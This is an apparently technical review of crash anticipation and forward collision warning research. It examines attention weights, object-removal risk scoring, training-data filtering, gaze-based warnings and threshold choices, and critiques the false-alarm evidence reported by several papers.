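A hand-written filter either keeps or discards an object, but a neural network can adjust how much influence each object has. It usually does this with attention, which gives each input a weight and adds up the weighted inputs. The survey *Vision-Based Traffic Accident Detection and Anticipation* (2023) notes that many crash anticipation models were inspired by an early attention-based design from 2016.

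One of its successors is DSTA, the subject of *A Dynamic Spatial-temporal Attention Network for Early Anticipation of Traffic Accidents* (2021). A detector supplies 19 candidate objects per frame, such as cars, buses and people. The network computes a score for each and converts the scores into weights:

weight of an object = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all the objects)

If three objects score 3, 0 and 0, their weights are 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. The network adds up the objects in those proportions, combines the result with its memory of the last half-second, and estimates the chance of a crash.

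The attention weights always add up to 100%, so on a quiet street with three parked cars, the cars share all the attention even though none is a threat. Attention can rank the objects in a scene, but the rest of the network still has to determine whether the top one is dangerous.

Object attention improved DSTA's scores on the DAD clips. Without it, average precision (AP), which is precision averaged over all levels of recall, fell from 72.3% to 68.2%, and the mean lead time fell from 1.50 to 1.33 seconds. But a DAD clip counts as a crash whether or not the car with the camera is involved, so the training also rewards the network for giving high weights to two other cars about to hit each other.

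In *An Attention-guided Multistream Feature Fusion Network for Localization of Risky Objects* (2022), Karim, Qin and Yin describe a related model, AM-Net, which gives every object its own risk score. They trained and tested it on 1,000 crash videos, and in 54.6% of these the crash did not involve the ego vehicle. They also retrained it with different kinds of information left out. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen risky object scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (50% is guessing).

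| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Position and size of each object, plus the motion and appearance of each object and of the whole frame | 85.11% |
| The same, without the appearance of the whole frame | 85.20% |
| The same, without any appearance | 85.47% |
| The same, without any appearance or the motion of the whole frame | 84.11% |
| No appearance, but all the motion, plus attention | 85.73% |

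The scenery's appearance made almost no difference to performance, but leaving out the motion of the whole frame lowered it by 1.4 percentage points. The movement of a passing hedge across the image shows how the ego vehicle is moving, even though the hedge is no threat, and the model must account for that motion to assess everything else.

Attention added only 0.26 points, though it also lengthened the mean lead time from 2.05 to 2.34 seconds. With 200 test videos, differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance. On another collection, DoTA, attention lowered the score from 79.3% to 75.7%. Karim and colleagues attribute the drop to the frame rate, because they trained the model on 20 frames per second and DoTA has 10. All 1,000 of their own videos contain a crash, so their results on those videos are weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary driving.

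A high attention weight doesn't prove that an object affected the result. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) challenges the assumption that it does, using a simulated self-driving car. It removes each object from the scene in turn, measures how much the car's driving changes, and judges the attention weights against that change.

### Removing an object to see what changes

Risk object identification builds a removal test into the system itself. Pao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Fields as Scene Affordance for Behavior Change-Based Visual Risk Object Identification*, describe the procedure, which dates from 2020:

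1. A network trained on driving videos predicts whether something in the scene will make the driver stop.
2. If it predicts a stop, the software erases one object from every frame and fills in the background.
3. The network repeats its prediction on the edited video.
4. The fall in the predicted chance of stopping is the object's risk score.
5. The software does this for every object and picks the one with the highest score.

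Suppose the network gives a 90% chance that the driver will stop. Removing the pedestrian on the crossing from the input lowers that chance to 20%, while removing an oncoming van instead lowers it only to 88%. Each object's score is the size of the drop, which is 70 points for the pedestrian and 2 for the van, so the system can ignore the van.

The test measures how the ego vehicle's driver would react, so a crash between two other cars should score low unless the driver would respond to it. The test can still miss real threats. If two pedestrians are crossing side by side, the driver would stop for either of them, so erasing one barely changes the prediction and both get low scores. The test can also give harmless objects high scores, because drivers don't react only to things they might hit. A car that brakes gently in a queue makes the driver behind brake too, but a warning about it would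 usually be a nuisance alert.

Earlier versions had two further problems, according to Pao and colleagues. They often picked vehicles in the opposite lane, and erasing objects from images was slow, at 0.43 seconds per prediction. Pao and colleagues' version converts the camera images into an overhead map and gives each point on it an energy, as some robots do to plan a path around obstacles:

energy = repulsion + attraction

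repulsion = the largest value of (K ÷ distance²) among all obstacles, where K is 1,000 for vehicles and pedestrians and 400 for road lines

attraction = 0.75 × distance to the point where the software expects the ego vehicle to be in three seconds

To remove an object, the software just deletes its repulsion, which cuts the time to 0.05 seconds.

The formula may also explain why oncoming cars matter less in this version. At a point in the ego vehicle's lane one metre from the centre line and five metres from an oncoming car, the line repels ten times as strongly as the car (400 ÷ 1² = 400, against 1,000 ÷ 5² = 40). Only the largest repulsion counts, so deleting the car changes nothing at that point.

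In a driving simulator, the new version made far fewer mistakes about the opposite lane. The table separates the effects of its parts. (The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, with 100 as the best possible.)

| Version | False positives in about 28,300 harmless opposite-lane cases | F1 score, all situations |
|---|---|---|
| Original, erasing objects from images | 1,951 (6.9%) | 41.0 |
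| Original plus the expected destination | 1,105 (3.9%) | 49.5 |
| Overhead map | 1,323 (4.7%) | 58.7 |
| Overhead map with energies | 694 (2.4%) | 61.3 |

Adding an estimate of where the ego vehicle was going removed 43% of these false positives by itself. That fits the truck studies, in which many unneeded alerts came while the driver was approaching or passing another vehicle.

The results were less encouraging on nuScenes, a collection of real videos of ordinary urban driving, where recall rose from 50.6% to 73.2% but precision fell from 50.8% to 45.5%. For every 100 real risk objects, the original version found 51 and wrongly flagged 49, while the new one found 73 and wrongly flagged 88. Pao and colleagues say their method significantly reduces false alarms in complex scenarios, but on nuScenes false alarms increased. They scored each version at the threshold that gave its best F1 score,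 so the new one might still do better at a stricter threshold.

The paper attributes the lower precision to errors in the overhead map. Small objects are particularly difficult. In the simulator, the F1 score was 73.5 for trucks but 46.9 for pedestrians. Like many hand-written filters, the method also depends on road markings, and it produced a false positive at a junction that had no lines.

*Towards Driver Behavior Understanding* (2026) describes a later design that goes back to camera images but does not paint in a background. It masks one road user at a time, using a type of network layer that can process images with missing pixels. The system picks the road user whose removal gives the highest predicted probability that the driver will continue. Because it still masks only one road user at a time, it could have the same trouble with two pedestrians side by side.

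### Choosing the crashes a model learns from

A model can only learn to ignore other people's crashes if its training data labels them as harmless. Goldshmidt and colleagues checked three public collections of crash videos and found that many of the crashes did not involve the car with the camera.

| Collection | Crashes involving the ego vehicle | Other crashes | Share not involving the ego vehicle |
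|---|---|---|---|
| DADA-2000 | 75 | 51 | 40.5% |
| DoTA | 327 | 255 | 43.8% |
| DAD | 13 | 150 | 92.0% |

A model trained on crashes like those in DAD learns mostly to recognise collisions between other vehicles. In a real car, it might sound an alarm about a collision two lanes away.

For their own models, Goldshmidt and colleagues excluded crashes and near-misses that did not involve the ego vehicle. They trained BADAS-Open on 1,500 public videos and BADAS-1.0 on 40,000 private ones, half of which show normal driving. Both models start from V-JEPA2, a large video network already trained to predict hidden parts of other footage.

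The researchers compared them with two older models, DSTA and UString, and with a rule-based FCW program. The program finds vehicles and lanes in the camera image and warns when an object comes within a set distance. The test counted only crashes that involved the ego vehicle. AUC here measures how well a system separates crash clips from safe ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | DAD | DADA-2000 | DoTA | Nexar |
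|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSTA | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| UString | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Rule-based FCW | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| BADAS-Open | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| BADAS-1.0 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The older models did little better than guessing. BADAS-Open had a clear lead only on DAD and on Nexar's own videos. On DADA-2000 and DoTA, it only tied with the rule-based program, which is a weak baseline. That program is open-source software that relies on a distance threshold, a method known to give false warnings in slow traffic, although Goldshmidt and colleagues call it "industrial".

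The paper's most striking result is also on DAD, where BADAS-1.0 had an AP of 0.94 and DSTA 0.06. That result rests on 13 crashes and 301 safe clips, so missing a single crash lowers recall by almost 8 percentage points. AP also depends heavily on the share of test clips that are crashes. Random scores would give an AP of about 0.04 on DAD but about 0.89 on DoTA, where nearly all the clips are crashes. DSTA's AP of 0.92 on DoTA is therefore almost as poor as its 0.06 on DAD.

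These comparisons can't show how much the filtering helped, because BADAS also has a newer network, different pretraining and different videos. The network matters a great deal. With the same filtered videos, AP was 0.71 when the researchers trained only a simple output layer on top of the pretrained network, and 0.93 when they trained the whole network. The missing experiment is to train the same network twice, with and without other people's crashes labelled as dangerous, and compare the false alarms.

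Wang and colleagues independently tested BADAS-Open on 1,219 videos from the same four collections. They divided the videos into one-second steps and counted a warning as correct if it came in the last five seconds before the event. BADAS-Open had an AUC of 0.61, and only 18% of its warnings were correct. Their own model did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.69 and 19% of its warnings correct.

This is much worse than in Nexar's tests, but the two tests reward different behaviour. Wang and colleagues seem to have kept crashes that did not involve the ego vehicle, since they use 1,284 DAD clips, exactly the number in DAD's original training set. If so, their test would penalise a model for correctly ignoring a collision between two other cars.

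### Adding safe scenes that look dangerous

To learn that some scenes resembling a crash involving its own car are harmless, a model needs hard negatives, which are safe training examples that look dangerous enough for it to misclassify. Leaving other people's crashes out of the training data doesn't teach it this.

In *Beyond the Beep*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026) ran BADAS-1.0 on millions of unlabelled drives and had people review the clips it scored as risky. Clips in which the reviewers saw no danger became hard negatives for the next model, BADAS-2.0.

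The false positive rate fell from 10.9% to 4.6%, or from about 73 false alarms to about 31 across 672 safe videos. The test used one two-second window from each video. The hard negatives were only one of several changes, however.

| | BADAS-1.0 | BADAS-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled videos | 40,000 | 178,500 |
| Crashes and near-misses | 20,000 | 24,100 |
| Safe examples | 20,000 | 119,500 |
| Hard-braking events | none | 34,900 |
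| Basis of the prediction | current video | current video and a prediction of the scene one second ahead |

Filtering out other people's crashes can't explain the drop, because BADAS-1.0 already did that. Hard negatives are a plausible cause. Goldshmidt and colleagues say the results confirm the effect of hard negatives, but they did not test it separately. They also added ordinary safe videos, searched for rare situations such as fog and animal crossings, and changed the network and the training method.

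The false positive rate can also fall sharply for other reasons. In another experiment, they trained a much smaller model with and without distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger one's scores as well as the labels. On 888 clips of rare situations, distillation cut the false positive rate from 20.6% to 9.1%.

BADAS-2.0 is better than BADAS-1.0 at separating dangerous clips from safe ones. On the same 888 clips, the AUC rose from 0.949 to 0.993. Both models warned at scores above 0.75, and BADAS-2.0 warned before 91.3% of the dangerous events, compared with 85.5% for BADAS-1.0. Training on more safe examples could have lowered all the scores, but that alone would not have led to warnings before more of the dangerous events. These results don't show which change between the models caused the improvement.

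The improvements on the other public collections are harder to believe. On DoTA, the AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.991. The figures for BADAS-1.0 are identical to those in the 2025 paper, so the researchers may not have run it again. Another model scored 0.983 on DoTA, even though it did worse than BADAS-1.0 on Nexar's videos. A change in the test procedure might explain part of the increase.

If a false positive rate of 4.6% held in ordinary driving, the system would wrongly flag about 83 windows an hour, which is still far too many. The actual rate could be much lower, because the safe test clips may be harder to classify than everyday traffic.

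Both BADAS papers come from Nexar, which sells the system and supplied the videos for the main tests. BADAS-Open and its code are public, so outsiders can check that version, but the 40,000 videos used to train BADAS-1.0 are not public.

### Accurate attention, more false alarms

If irrelevant objects cause false alarms, a model that attends to the right object might give fewer. Goldshmidt and colleagues measured both attention and false alarms for four models. For 1,894 clips of dangerous situations, they turned each model's attention weights into a heat map and checked whether its brightest point fell inside a box that people had drawn around the danger. A random point would fall inside the box 11.5% of the time.

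| Model | Size (millions of parameters) | Brightest point on the danger | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADAS-1.0 | 300 | 49.8% | 10.9% |
| BADAS-2.0 | 300 | 52.4% | 4.6% |
| BADAS-2.0-Flash-Lite | 22 | 69.8% | 12.2% |
| BADAS-2.0-Flash | 86 | 72.1% | 9.7% |

Flash's attention was on the danger far more often than the full BADAS-2.0's was, but Flash gave more than twice as many false alarms.

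One possible reason is that the heat maps come from clips that contain a real danger, while false alarms happen in clips that don't. Another is that accurate attention doesn't necessarily prevent false alarms, because a model can attend only to a car that is about to turn off the road and still wrongly predict a crash.

The threshold may also explain part of the difference. Flash and the full model ranked the clips about equally well, with mean APs of 0.941 and 0.940, so Flash may give higher scores overall. With a stricter threshold, Flash might have a false positive rate similar to the full model's.

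The heat maps are still useful for showing an engineer what a warning may have been about, but they are a poor measure of how well a model ignores irrelevant content.

### Blanking out the rest of the scene

The most direct way to stop a model from responding to irrelevant content would be to black out that content before the model receives the image. One small experiment suggests that this could backfire. In *Domain-Enhanced Dual-Branch Model for Efficient and Interpretable Accident Anticipation*, Guan, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested how their model would cope with a faulty camera, using four damaged versions of a crash video.

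| Damage | Effect on the model's crash score |
|---|---|
| Half the resolution | Little change |
| Random noise | Fairly stable |
| Right half of the picture covered | More likely to predict a crash |
| Half-second gaps at regular intervals | More likely to predict a crash, with the score rising and falling along with the gaps |

Guan and colleagues suggest that missing images resemble footage from dashcams that were damaged in a crash. If so, the model had learned to associate a sudden dark picture with an accident, and a filter that blacked out half the road would produce the same signal.

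The experiment used a single video, which ended in a crash, so it doesn't measure how often covered images would cause false alarms in safe driving. It also didn't test a model trained on partly covered images from the start, which might learn to ignore black areas.

Blanking the background also removes relevant information. AM-Net did worse without the motion of the whole frame, and Pao and colleagues' method needs road lines to tell an oncoming car from one that is in the way.

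No published experiment seems to compare how many false alarms a crash anticipation model raises on the same safe driving videos with and without irrelevant content. AM-Net's tests come closest, but they used only crash videos and removed types of information instead of particular objects. Vasileva ran the opposite test, erasing the road user involved in the crash.

Vasileva's editing method could be adapted for the missing experiment. Erasing a road user changed a median of 44% of the pixels inside the box around it but only 7% outside, about the same as the 6% that changed when the editor was told to alter nothing. A researcher could erase harmless bystanders from safe clips, with recoloured bystanders as a control, and see whether the false alarms disappear. Making the same edits to crash clips would show whether the model then missed real threats.

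Another option is to keep the background but make it useless for prediction. *EQ-TAA* (2025) describes using a video generator to create two versions of each training clip, one with an accident and one without. If the same street appears in both, a model can't predict the accident by recognising the street, and has to learn from what the road users do.

### Training on crashes without expecting them everywhere

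A model that learns from many crashes might predict them in harmless traffic. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested for this in a world model, which is software that generates video of what may happen next. Self-driving cars can use such models to compare actions before choosing one.

Most driving world models learn from recordings that contain almost no crashes. Given the scene half a second before each of 100 real crashes involving the ego vehicle, two of these models, Vista and GEM, generated video containing a collision in only 9% and 12% of cases, respectively. In the rest, the other car might fade away or keep pace with the ego vehicle, so that the gap never closed.

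The researchers trained their own model on about 6,200 crash clips and 9,400 clips of normal driving. During training, they gave extra weight to errors in the parts of the picture that contained road users and normal weight to errors elsewhere. This reduces the background's influence without hiding it. The model generated a collision in 86% of the crash scenes.

Collisions seldom appeared in safe clips. The rate was 8% in 50 safe clips from the same collection as the crash videos, and at most 1% in 100 clips from nuScenes. The 8% matters more because the model could have linked the look of those dashcam videos with accidents. If it had done so to any great extent, the rate would have been much closer to 86%. Still, 8% is only four clips, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. Vista and GEM also had lower rates, at 2% each.

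The researchers did not report how much the extra weight on road users contributed to these results. They tested its separate effect only on how closely the generated road users followed a path they specified. The model also had an advantage over a crash warning system, because it received the path the ego vehicle went on to take.

In each of six further trials, a van approached a pedestrian dummy that crossed the road. At ten moments in each trial, the researchers used each world model to choose between driving on and braking. Before the dummy started to cross, the new model led to unneeded braking in 3 of 30 decisions, all at the last moment before the crossing began, while Vista led to none. Once the dummy was crossing, the new model led to braking in all 30 decisions and Vista in only 9.

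The decisions used recorded images because the new model takes about 23 seconds to generate a 25-frame video, which is much too slow for a moving car.

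## Can the road, the hour or the driver's gaze tell a system when to stay silent?

Knowing the road, the hour or what the driver has seen could help a system decide when to warn, but there is little evidence that it reduces false alarms. Records of fatal crashes don't show how risky a setting is per mile driven. The most direct test of using drivers' gaze had only 46 cases, and the version that did best gave more unneeded warnings than an ordinary system. Waiting for more evidence before warning can also help, but it leaves the driver less time to brake.

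### Rules from fatal crash records

A camera can detect a pedestrian, but the picture doesn't show how often fatal crashes happen in that kind of place at that hour. Li, Karim and colleagues (2021), in *Crash Report Data Analysis for Creating Scenario-Wise, Spatio-Temporal Attention Guidance*, tried to supply this information from the US government's database of fatal crashes. They analysed 162,104 crashes from 2013 to 2017 in four steps:

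1. They set aside crashes in unusual scenarios, such as those involving school buses, roadworks or bad weather. This left 128,149 crashes (79%) in a "common scenario".
2. They sorted these into 184 groups by the type of road and the position on it, such as the roadside of a local road, by a driveway.
3. They counted each group's crashes by month and hour, and merged groups with similar patterns. Where weekdays and weekends differed, they separated the two, which gave six clusters. (The weekend pattern ran from noon on Friday to 9 am on Sunday.)
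4. Within each cluster, they looked for association rules that link the month and hour to the type of crash.

Two numbers describe the strength of a rule:

confidence = fatal crashes of one type in that month and hour ÷ all fatal crashes in that month and hour

lift = confidence ÷ that type's share of all fatal crashes in the cluster

For example, between midnight and 1 am in May, 53.1% of fatal crashes on fast roads away from junctions began with a vehicle hitting a pedestrian. That share was 2.2 times as large as in the cluster overall (a lift of 2.2).

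In the proposed system, neural networks identify the road type and find the lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. The software then looks up the rules for that place and time and ignores objects that don't match them. In one example, on a local road at 6:24 am on a weekday in March, the strongest rule concerned pedestrians. The system flagged a pedestrian about 5 feet ahead in the car's lane. It ignored another on the far pavement, an oncoming car and vehicles in a garage.

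A simple filter based on lanes and distance would have made the same choices, so the example doesn't show what the crash records added. The system also flags a pedestrian only within 10 feet. A car at 20 mph covers that distance in about a third of a second, which is too little time for a useful warning.

Qin, Yin and colleagues (2020) tested some of the neural networks in *Crash Prediction and Avoidance by Identifying and Evaluating Risk Factors*, a report on the same project for the US Department of Transportation. One network sorted single video frames into "crash", "pre-crash" (the last two seconds before a crash) and "no crash" (the three seconds before that). On 900 test frames, its precision and recall were at least 90% for every class.

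This result is weak evidence about false alarms. The "no crash" frames all came from videos that ended in a crash, so none showed an ordinary drive. Qin and colleagues also split the frames at random between training and testing. Frames a fraction of a second apart could end up in both sets, so the network could score well by recognising a video from the training set. The network misclassified about 2% of the "no crash" frames. Even if that rate held on the road, it would mean about one error every ten seconds at the project's five frames per second.

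Neither publication measured whether the crash-record rules reduced false alarms. Both showed example pictures with and without the rules, and Li and colleagues left a proper test to future work.

### Common settings and risky settings

A more basic problem is that crash records show what share of crashes happen in a setting, not how dangerous each mile driven there is. Suppose 60 fatal crashes a year happen on one type of road and 10 on another. If people drive 6 billion miles a year on the first and 200 million on the second, the first has one fatal crash per 100 million miles and the second has five. A system that relied on the counts would warn more readily on the safer road.

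A warning system needs the rate because the best threshold depends on the base rate of real threats. If threats are five times as common per close approach on one road as on another, the system should warn on the first road with about a fifth as much evidence (measured by the likelihood ratio). This would help because it uses information that the video may not contain. But it requires exposure data, meaning how many miles people drive on each type of road at each hour and, for pedestrian crashes, how many people are walking there. The Tesla study's figures on false alarms by road type also lack exposure data, since they are shares of warnings.

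The association rules also only describe what kind of crash is likely if a fatal crash happens. Suppose a road has 100 fatal crashes by day, 20 of them involving pedestrians, and 30 at night, 15 of them involving pedestrians. The pedestrian share rises from 20% to 50% at night, although the number of fatal pedestrian crashes falls from 20 to 15. Whether each pedestrian is in more danger at night depends on how many people are out walking, which the database doesn't record.

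Li and colleagues calculated the share of the cluster's past fatal crashes that fell in the March example's month and hour, but they describe the result, 3.7%, as the chance of "involving a fatal crash". The decimal point is probably also misplaced, and the intended figure was probably 0.37%. There are 288 combinations of month and hour, so the average share is 0.35%. Qin and colleagues correctly give this average as the cut-off for a rule, but Li and colleagues print it as 3.472%.

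If the rules were used as a strict filter, they could leave people unprotected at unusual times. On slower roads on weekdays, the pedestrian rules mostly cover 5 am to 8 am and 5 pm to midnight, so a child who crosses at 3 pm would match no rule. In another of the example scenes, the software found no rule, so it gave no vehicle special attention. Letting the time and place adjust the threshold slightly would be safer, because strong evidence from the camera could still trigger a warning at any hour.

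### A threshold that moves with the scene

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Eyes on the Road, Mind Beyond Vision*, describe a crash anticipation model called CAMERA whose threshold does move. The model takes in dashcam video, a written description of the scene and a map of where a driver would look. It estimates the chance of a crash and warns if that exceeds:

threshold = 0.5 + (a × uncertainty of gaze) − (b × complexity of the scene)

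The model learns the weights a and b, and the warning threshold always stays between 0.3 and 0.7. A busy junction lowers the threshold, so the system warns more readily there. An empty road raises it, as does a gaze spread over many parts of the scene.

Zhang and colleagues say that the moving threshold significantly reduces false positives, but they don't report a false positive rate. Their main measures are average precision (AP), AUC and lead time. On the DADA-2000 crash videos, AP rose to 81%, from 75% for the best earlier model, and AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.90. AP and AUC cover all thresholds, so they can't show whether one way of setting the threshold is better than another. The researchers also tested the model after removing three other parts one at a time, but they never replaced the moving threshold with a fixed one.

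The example videos don't show whether an adaptive threshold works better than a fixed one either. In one safe clip, CAMERA's threshold fell to 0.38 because the street was busy, while the estimated risk never went above 0.29. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would also have avoided a false alarm, by a wider margin. In a crash clip, CAMERA warned a quarter of a second earlier than it would have with a fixed threshold, but any lower threshold tends to produce earlier warnings.

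There is also a theoretical objection to moving the threshold, because CAMERA's risk estimate already uses the scene description and the gaze map. If the estimate is a good probability, the threshold should depend only on how much harm a miss and a false alarm do, as in Motro and colleagues' rule. Moving it according to the same information counts that information twice. Moving it would make sense if the amount of harm changed, for instance if an unneeded beep did more harm at a busy junction. But that would be a reason to raise the threshold there, and CAMERA lowers it.

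The model's inputs may not be available in a real car. The gaze maps in DADA-2000 come from people who watched the videos, not from the drivers in them. Some of the written descriptions name the hazard, such as a motorbike running a red light. The model also processes each stretch of video forwards and backwards, so its estimate for one moment can draw on later frames.

CAMERA would be least likely to warn a driver whose eyes are wandering on a quiet road, because both conditions raise the threshold. That could describe a tired driver approaching a broken-down lorry on an empty motorway.

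### What the driver last saw

Researchers have long tried to take account of the driver. SAVE-IT, the US programme behind Smith and Zhang's 2004 review, studied warnings that adapt to the driver's state. AttenD (2009) keeps a time allowance that runs down while the driver looks away from the road and refills when the driver looks back. *GazeFCW* (2019) describes a system that uses the driver's gaze direction to filter out unneeded collision warnings.

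The driver's gaze provides evidence that the forward camera can't, which helps to predict whether the driver will deal with the situation unaided and so whether a warning is needed. It doesn't help to predict whether the car ahead will turn off, so it can't show that an alarm is false in the sense used here.

Suppose that in a certain kind of situation, a crash would follow 5% of the time if the driver did nothing. If an attentive driver fails to respond 1% of the time, the chance of a crash is 0.05%. If a driver looking at a phone fails to respond 30% of the time, the chance is 1.5%. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the system should warn when the chance of a crash is above about 0.1%, so it should warn only the driver looking at the phone.

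In *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance*, Biswas, Gideon and colleagues (2024) modelled what the driver believes about the car ahead. They assume that a driver who looks away thinks the car is still moving at the speed it had when last seen. If it has slowed, the driver is underestimating the danger, and the system should warn sooner.

Their system starts from a conventional forward collision warning (FCW) formula, which assumes that the car ahead might brake as hard as it can at any moment. It then adds a term for the driver's mistaken belief:

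warning distance = own speed × reaction time + own braking distance − braking distance of the car ahead + 1.8 × (speed the driver last saw − actual speed of the car ahead)

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second when the driver looks down, and the car ahead then slows to 15. With a reaction time of one second and maximum braking of 6 metres per second squared, the conventional formula gives a warning distance of about 35 metres. Because the driver still believes the car ahead is doing 20, the extra term adds 1.8 × 5 = 9 metres, for a total of about 44 metres.

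If the driver is watching the car ahead, the last speed seen is the actual speed, so the extra term is zero and the system behaves exactly like the conventional one. It therefore can't remove any of the unneeded warnings that attentive drivers get. It mainly warns distracted drivers earlier, and it warns later only if the car ahead has sped up while the driver was looking away. To reduce warnings overall, a designer would have to shorten the basic warning distance and rely on the gaze term to protect distracted drivers.

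#### The test

Biswas and colleagues used recordings of the 2,033 warnings from the Range Rover Evoque and the Volvo S90 that Seaman and colleagues had rated. Analysts had labelled the driver distracted in only 79 of them. After discarding cases with poor tracking, the researchers kept 32 of those 79 and added 28 with an undistracted driver, favouring the more dangerous ones. Three people then watched the road and the driver in each recording and voted on whether a warning had been needed.

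The published rates fit 15 cases in which the majority thought a warning was needed and 31 in which it did not. These add up to only 46 of the 60 cases, and the paper doesn't account for the other 14. The table converts the rates back into counts.

| System | Needed warnings given (of 15) | Unneeded warnings given (of 31) |
|---|---|---|
| AttenD, gaze only | 9 | 12 |
| AttenD, gaze and road danger | 1 | 0 |
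| Learned forecast, ignoring gaze | 14 | 29 |
| Learned forecast, using gaze | 14 | 26 |
| Conventional FCW formula | 6 | 5 |
| Conventional formula with gaze term | 11 | 9 |

Adding the gaze term raised recall from 40% to 73%, but it also raised the false positive rate, measured per recorded warning, from 16% to 29%. Biswas and colleagues conclude that their method brings "a significant reduction in the false positive rate", but this is true only relative to the gaze-only version of AttenD and the learned forecasts. About 55% of the warnings issued were needed, whether or not the method included the gaze term.

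The gaze term seems to add some evidence. If the conventional system had given extra warnings at random until it had four more false alarms, it would have caught only one or two more of the cases that needed a warning, compared with the five more caught with the gaze term. But Biswas and colleagues don't report the fair comparison, which is with the conventional formula set to a longer warning distance so that it also gives nine false alarms.

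The two learned forecasts come closer to a fair comparison. Both use a neural network, trained on recordings of other traffic, to predict where the two cars will go over the next three seconds. Adding what the driver had seen to the network's input removed three unneeded warnings and no needed ones. A relevance filter should do exactly this, but a difference of three cases could easily be chance, and the system still warned in 26 of the 31 cases that didn't need it. The network often predicted that the car ahead would slow down and that the driver behind would not.

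All these figures are very uncertain. With only 15 cases that needed a warning, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 89% with the gaze term and from 20% to 64% without it. Every case also began with a warning from the car's own system, so the test can't show how any of the methods would handle threats that the car had missed. A person marked when each driver was looking at the other vehicle, but a car would have to work this out from a camera and would make more errors.

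### Looking without noticing

Gaze is better evidence that a driver has missed something than that the driver has noticed it. A driver who hasn't looked at a car since it began to brake can't have seen it brake, but one who is looking straight at it may be thinking about something else and not notice, which psychologists call "looking but failing to see".

Biswas and colleagues recorded some cases in which the driver was watching the road but did nothing, and the observers agreed that a warning was needed. The gaze term is zero in such cases, so it doesn't help. A drowsy driver can also be facing the road and still react slowly. Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues report that where drowsy drivers are looking affects how well a warning works (*Gaze position modulates the effectiveness of forward collision warnings for drowsy drivers*, 2019).

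The simplest gaze filter would stay silent whenever the driver seemed attentive. In the Evoque and the Volvo, that would have removed about 96% of all warnings, since analysts had labelled the driver as distracted in only 79 of 2,033. But 160 of the warnings were about a possible crash. Even if the driver was distracted in 79 of those, the filter would have silenced the other 81. Many of those drivers had probably seen the danger, but any who were looking without noticing it would have received no warning.

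How much this matters depends on how often it happens. In the earlier example, the system could stay silent for attentive drivers because they failed to respond only 1% of the time. If they failed 5% of the time, the chance of a crash would be 0.25%, and the system should warn them too.

A system would be safer if it used gaze mainly to warn earlier when the driver looks away, as Biswas and colleagues do, and was cautious about staying silent when the driver looks ahead. Even then, some distracted drivers would get no extra help. If a driver looks at a phone for ten seconds while the car ahead holds a steady speed, the gaze term stays at zero. The term also needs a last-seen speed, which doesn't exist for a car that cut in while the driver was looking down.

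Braking is stronger evidence than a glance that the driver has noticed the hazard. But a system that waits for the driver to brake has less time to warn one who doesn't.

### Waiting for more evidence

When a situation is unclear, a system can also watch for a moment longer before it decides. Another second of video may show the car ahead turning off or continuing to slow. Raising the warning threshold also delays warnings when the risk builds gradually, but it doesn't add any evidence.

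The longer a system waits to warn, the harder the driver has to brake. In the earlier example of a car 30 metres behind a slower one, a driver warned at once could avoid contact by braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. If the system waits one second, the driver has to brake at 5. If it waits a second and a half to see whether the car ahead will turn off, the driver has to brake at 10, which is about the limit for tyres on a dry road. Waiting therefore works best for dangers that develop slowly or that the system detects early.

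Wang and colleagues built this kind of waiting into VLAlert, the model that chooses between staying silent, observing and alerting. Once a second, a vision-language model processes eight recent frames and writes a few words about the danger in each. Two smaller networks estimate the danger and choose an action based on the vision-language model's internal activity while it writes.

The choice also determines which frames the model examines next. The eight frames cover a long stretch of video after "silent", a medium stretch after "observe", and a short stretch in more detail after "alert". The system can go straight from silence to an alert only if it gives the alert a probability above 60%. The driver hears a warning only after two "alert" decisions in a row, and no new warning can follow for three seconds.

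The next table gives fuller results from their comparison with BADAS-Open, which they call Open-BADAS. Each "tick" is one of the one-second steps.

| | VLAlert | Open-BADAS |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous videos with at least one alert | 88.4% | 88.2% |
| Alert ticks that were correct | 18.8% | 18.4% |
| AUC, per tick | 0.689 | 0.610 |
| Utility score | 0.488 | 0.475 |

More than four in five of VLAlert's alert ticks were therefore false. The other published rates imply that it gave an alert on about four in ten of the ticks that needed none. These figures describe decisions before the two-in-a-row rule, so a driver would hear fewer separate warnings than they suggest, but the paper gives no rate of warnings per hour or per mile. Precision would be much lower on real roads, where danger is rarer.

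The comparison also uses a version of BADAS that Wang and colleagues retrained on their own videos, rather than the published model. They adjusted only its final layers and left the main video network unchanged. A similar shortcut did much worse than full training in Goldshmidt and colleagues' tests.

The "observe" action seems to have contributed little. Wang and colleagues retrained the part of the system that chooses the action, first counting "observe" as silence and then as an alert. These two versions had F1 scores of 0.255 and 0.254, compared with 0.256 for the system with all three actions. The AUC differed slightly more, at 0.705 and 0.726 compared with 0.734. The test changed only the labels, so it didn't measure how much the system gains by looking at different frames while it waits.

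The effect may be small partly because the model had few examples to learn from. Only about 5% of the training ticks were labelled "observe", and 95% of those came from a single collection, DoTA. The labelling rule also makes every tick in the last five seconds an "alert". In the DADA crash videos, Zhao, Zou and colleagues found that danger appears on average only 1.66 seconds before the crash. Many "alert" ticks therefore probably show ordinary traffic, and a model that sensibly waited for the danger to appear would score lower.

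### A utility score that tolerates false alarms

Wang and colleagues propose the Driver-Aware Utility Score (DAUS) to judge a warning system on several qualities at once:

DAUS = (ranking × recall × precision × lead time)^(1/4)

Ranking is the average precision at different times before the crash. Recall is the share of dangerous videos with an alert, and precision is the share of alert ticks that are correct. Lead time is the average warning time divided by five seconds, capped at 1. The score multiplies its parts, so a system that gets zero on one of them gets zero overall.

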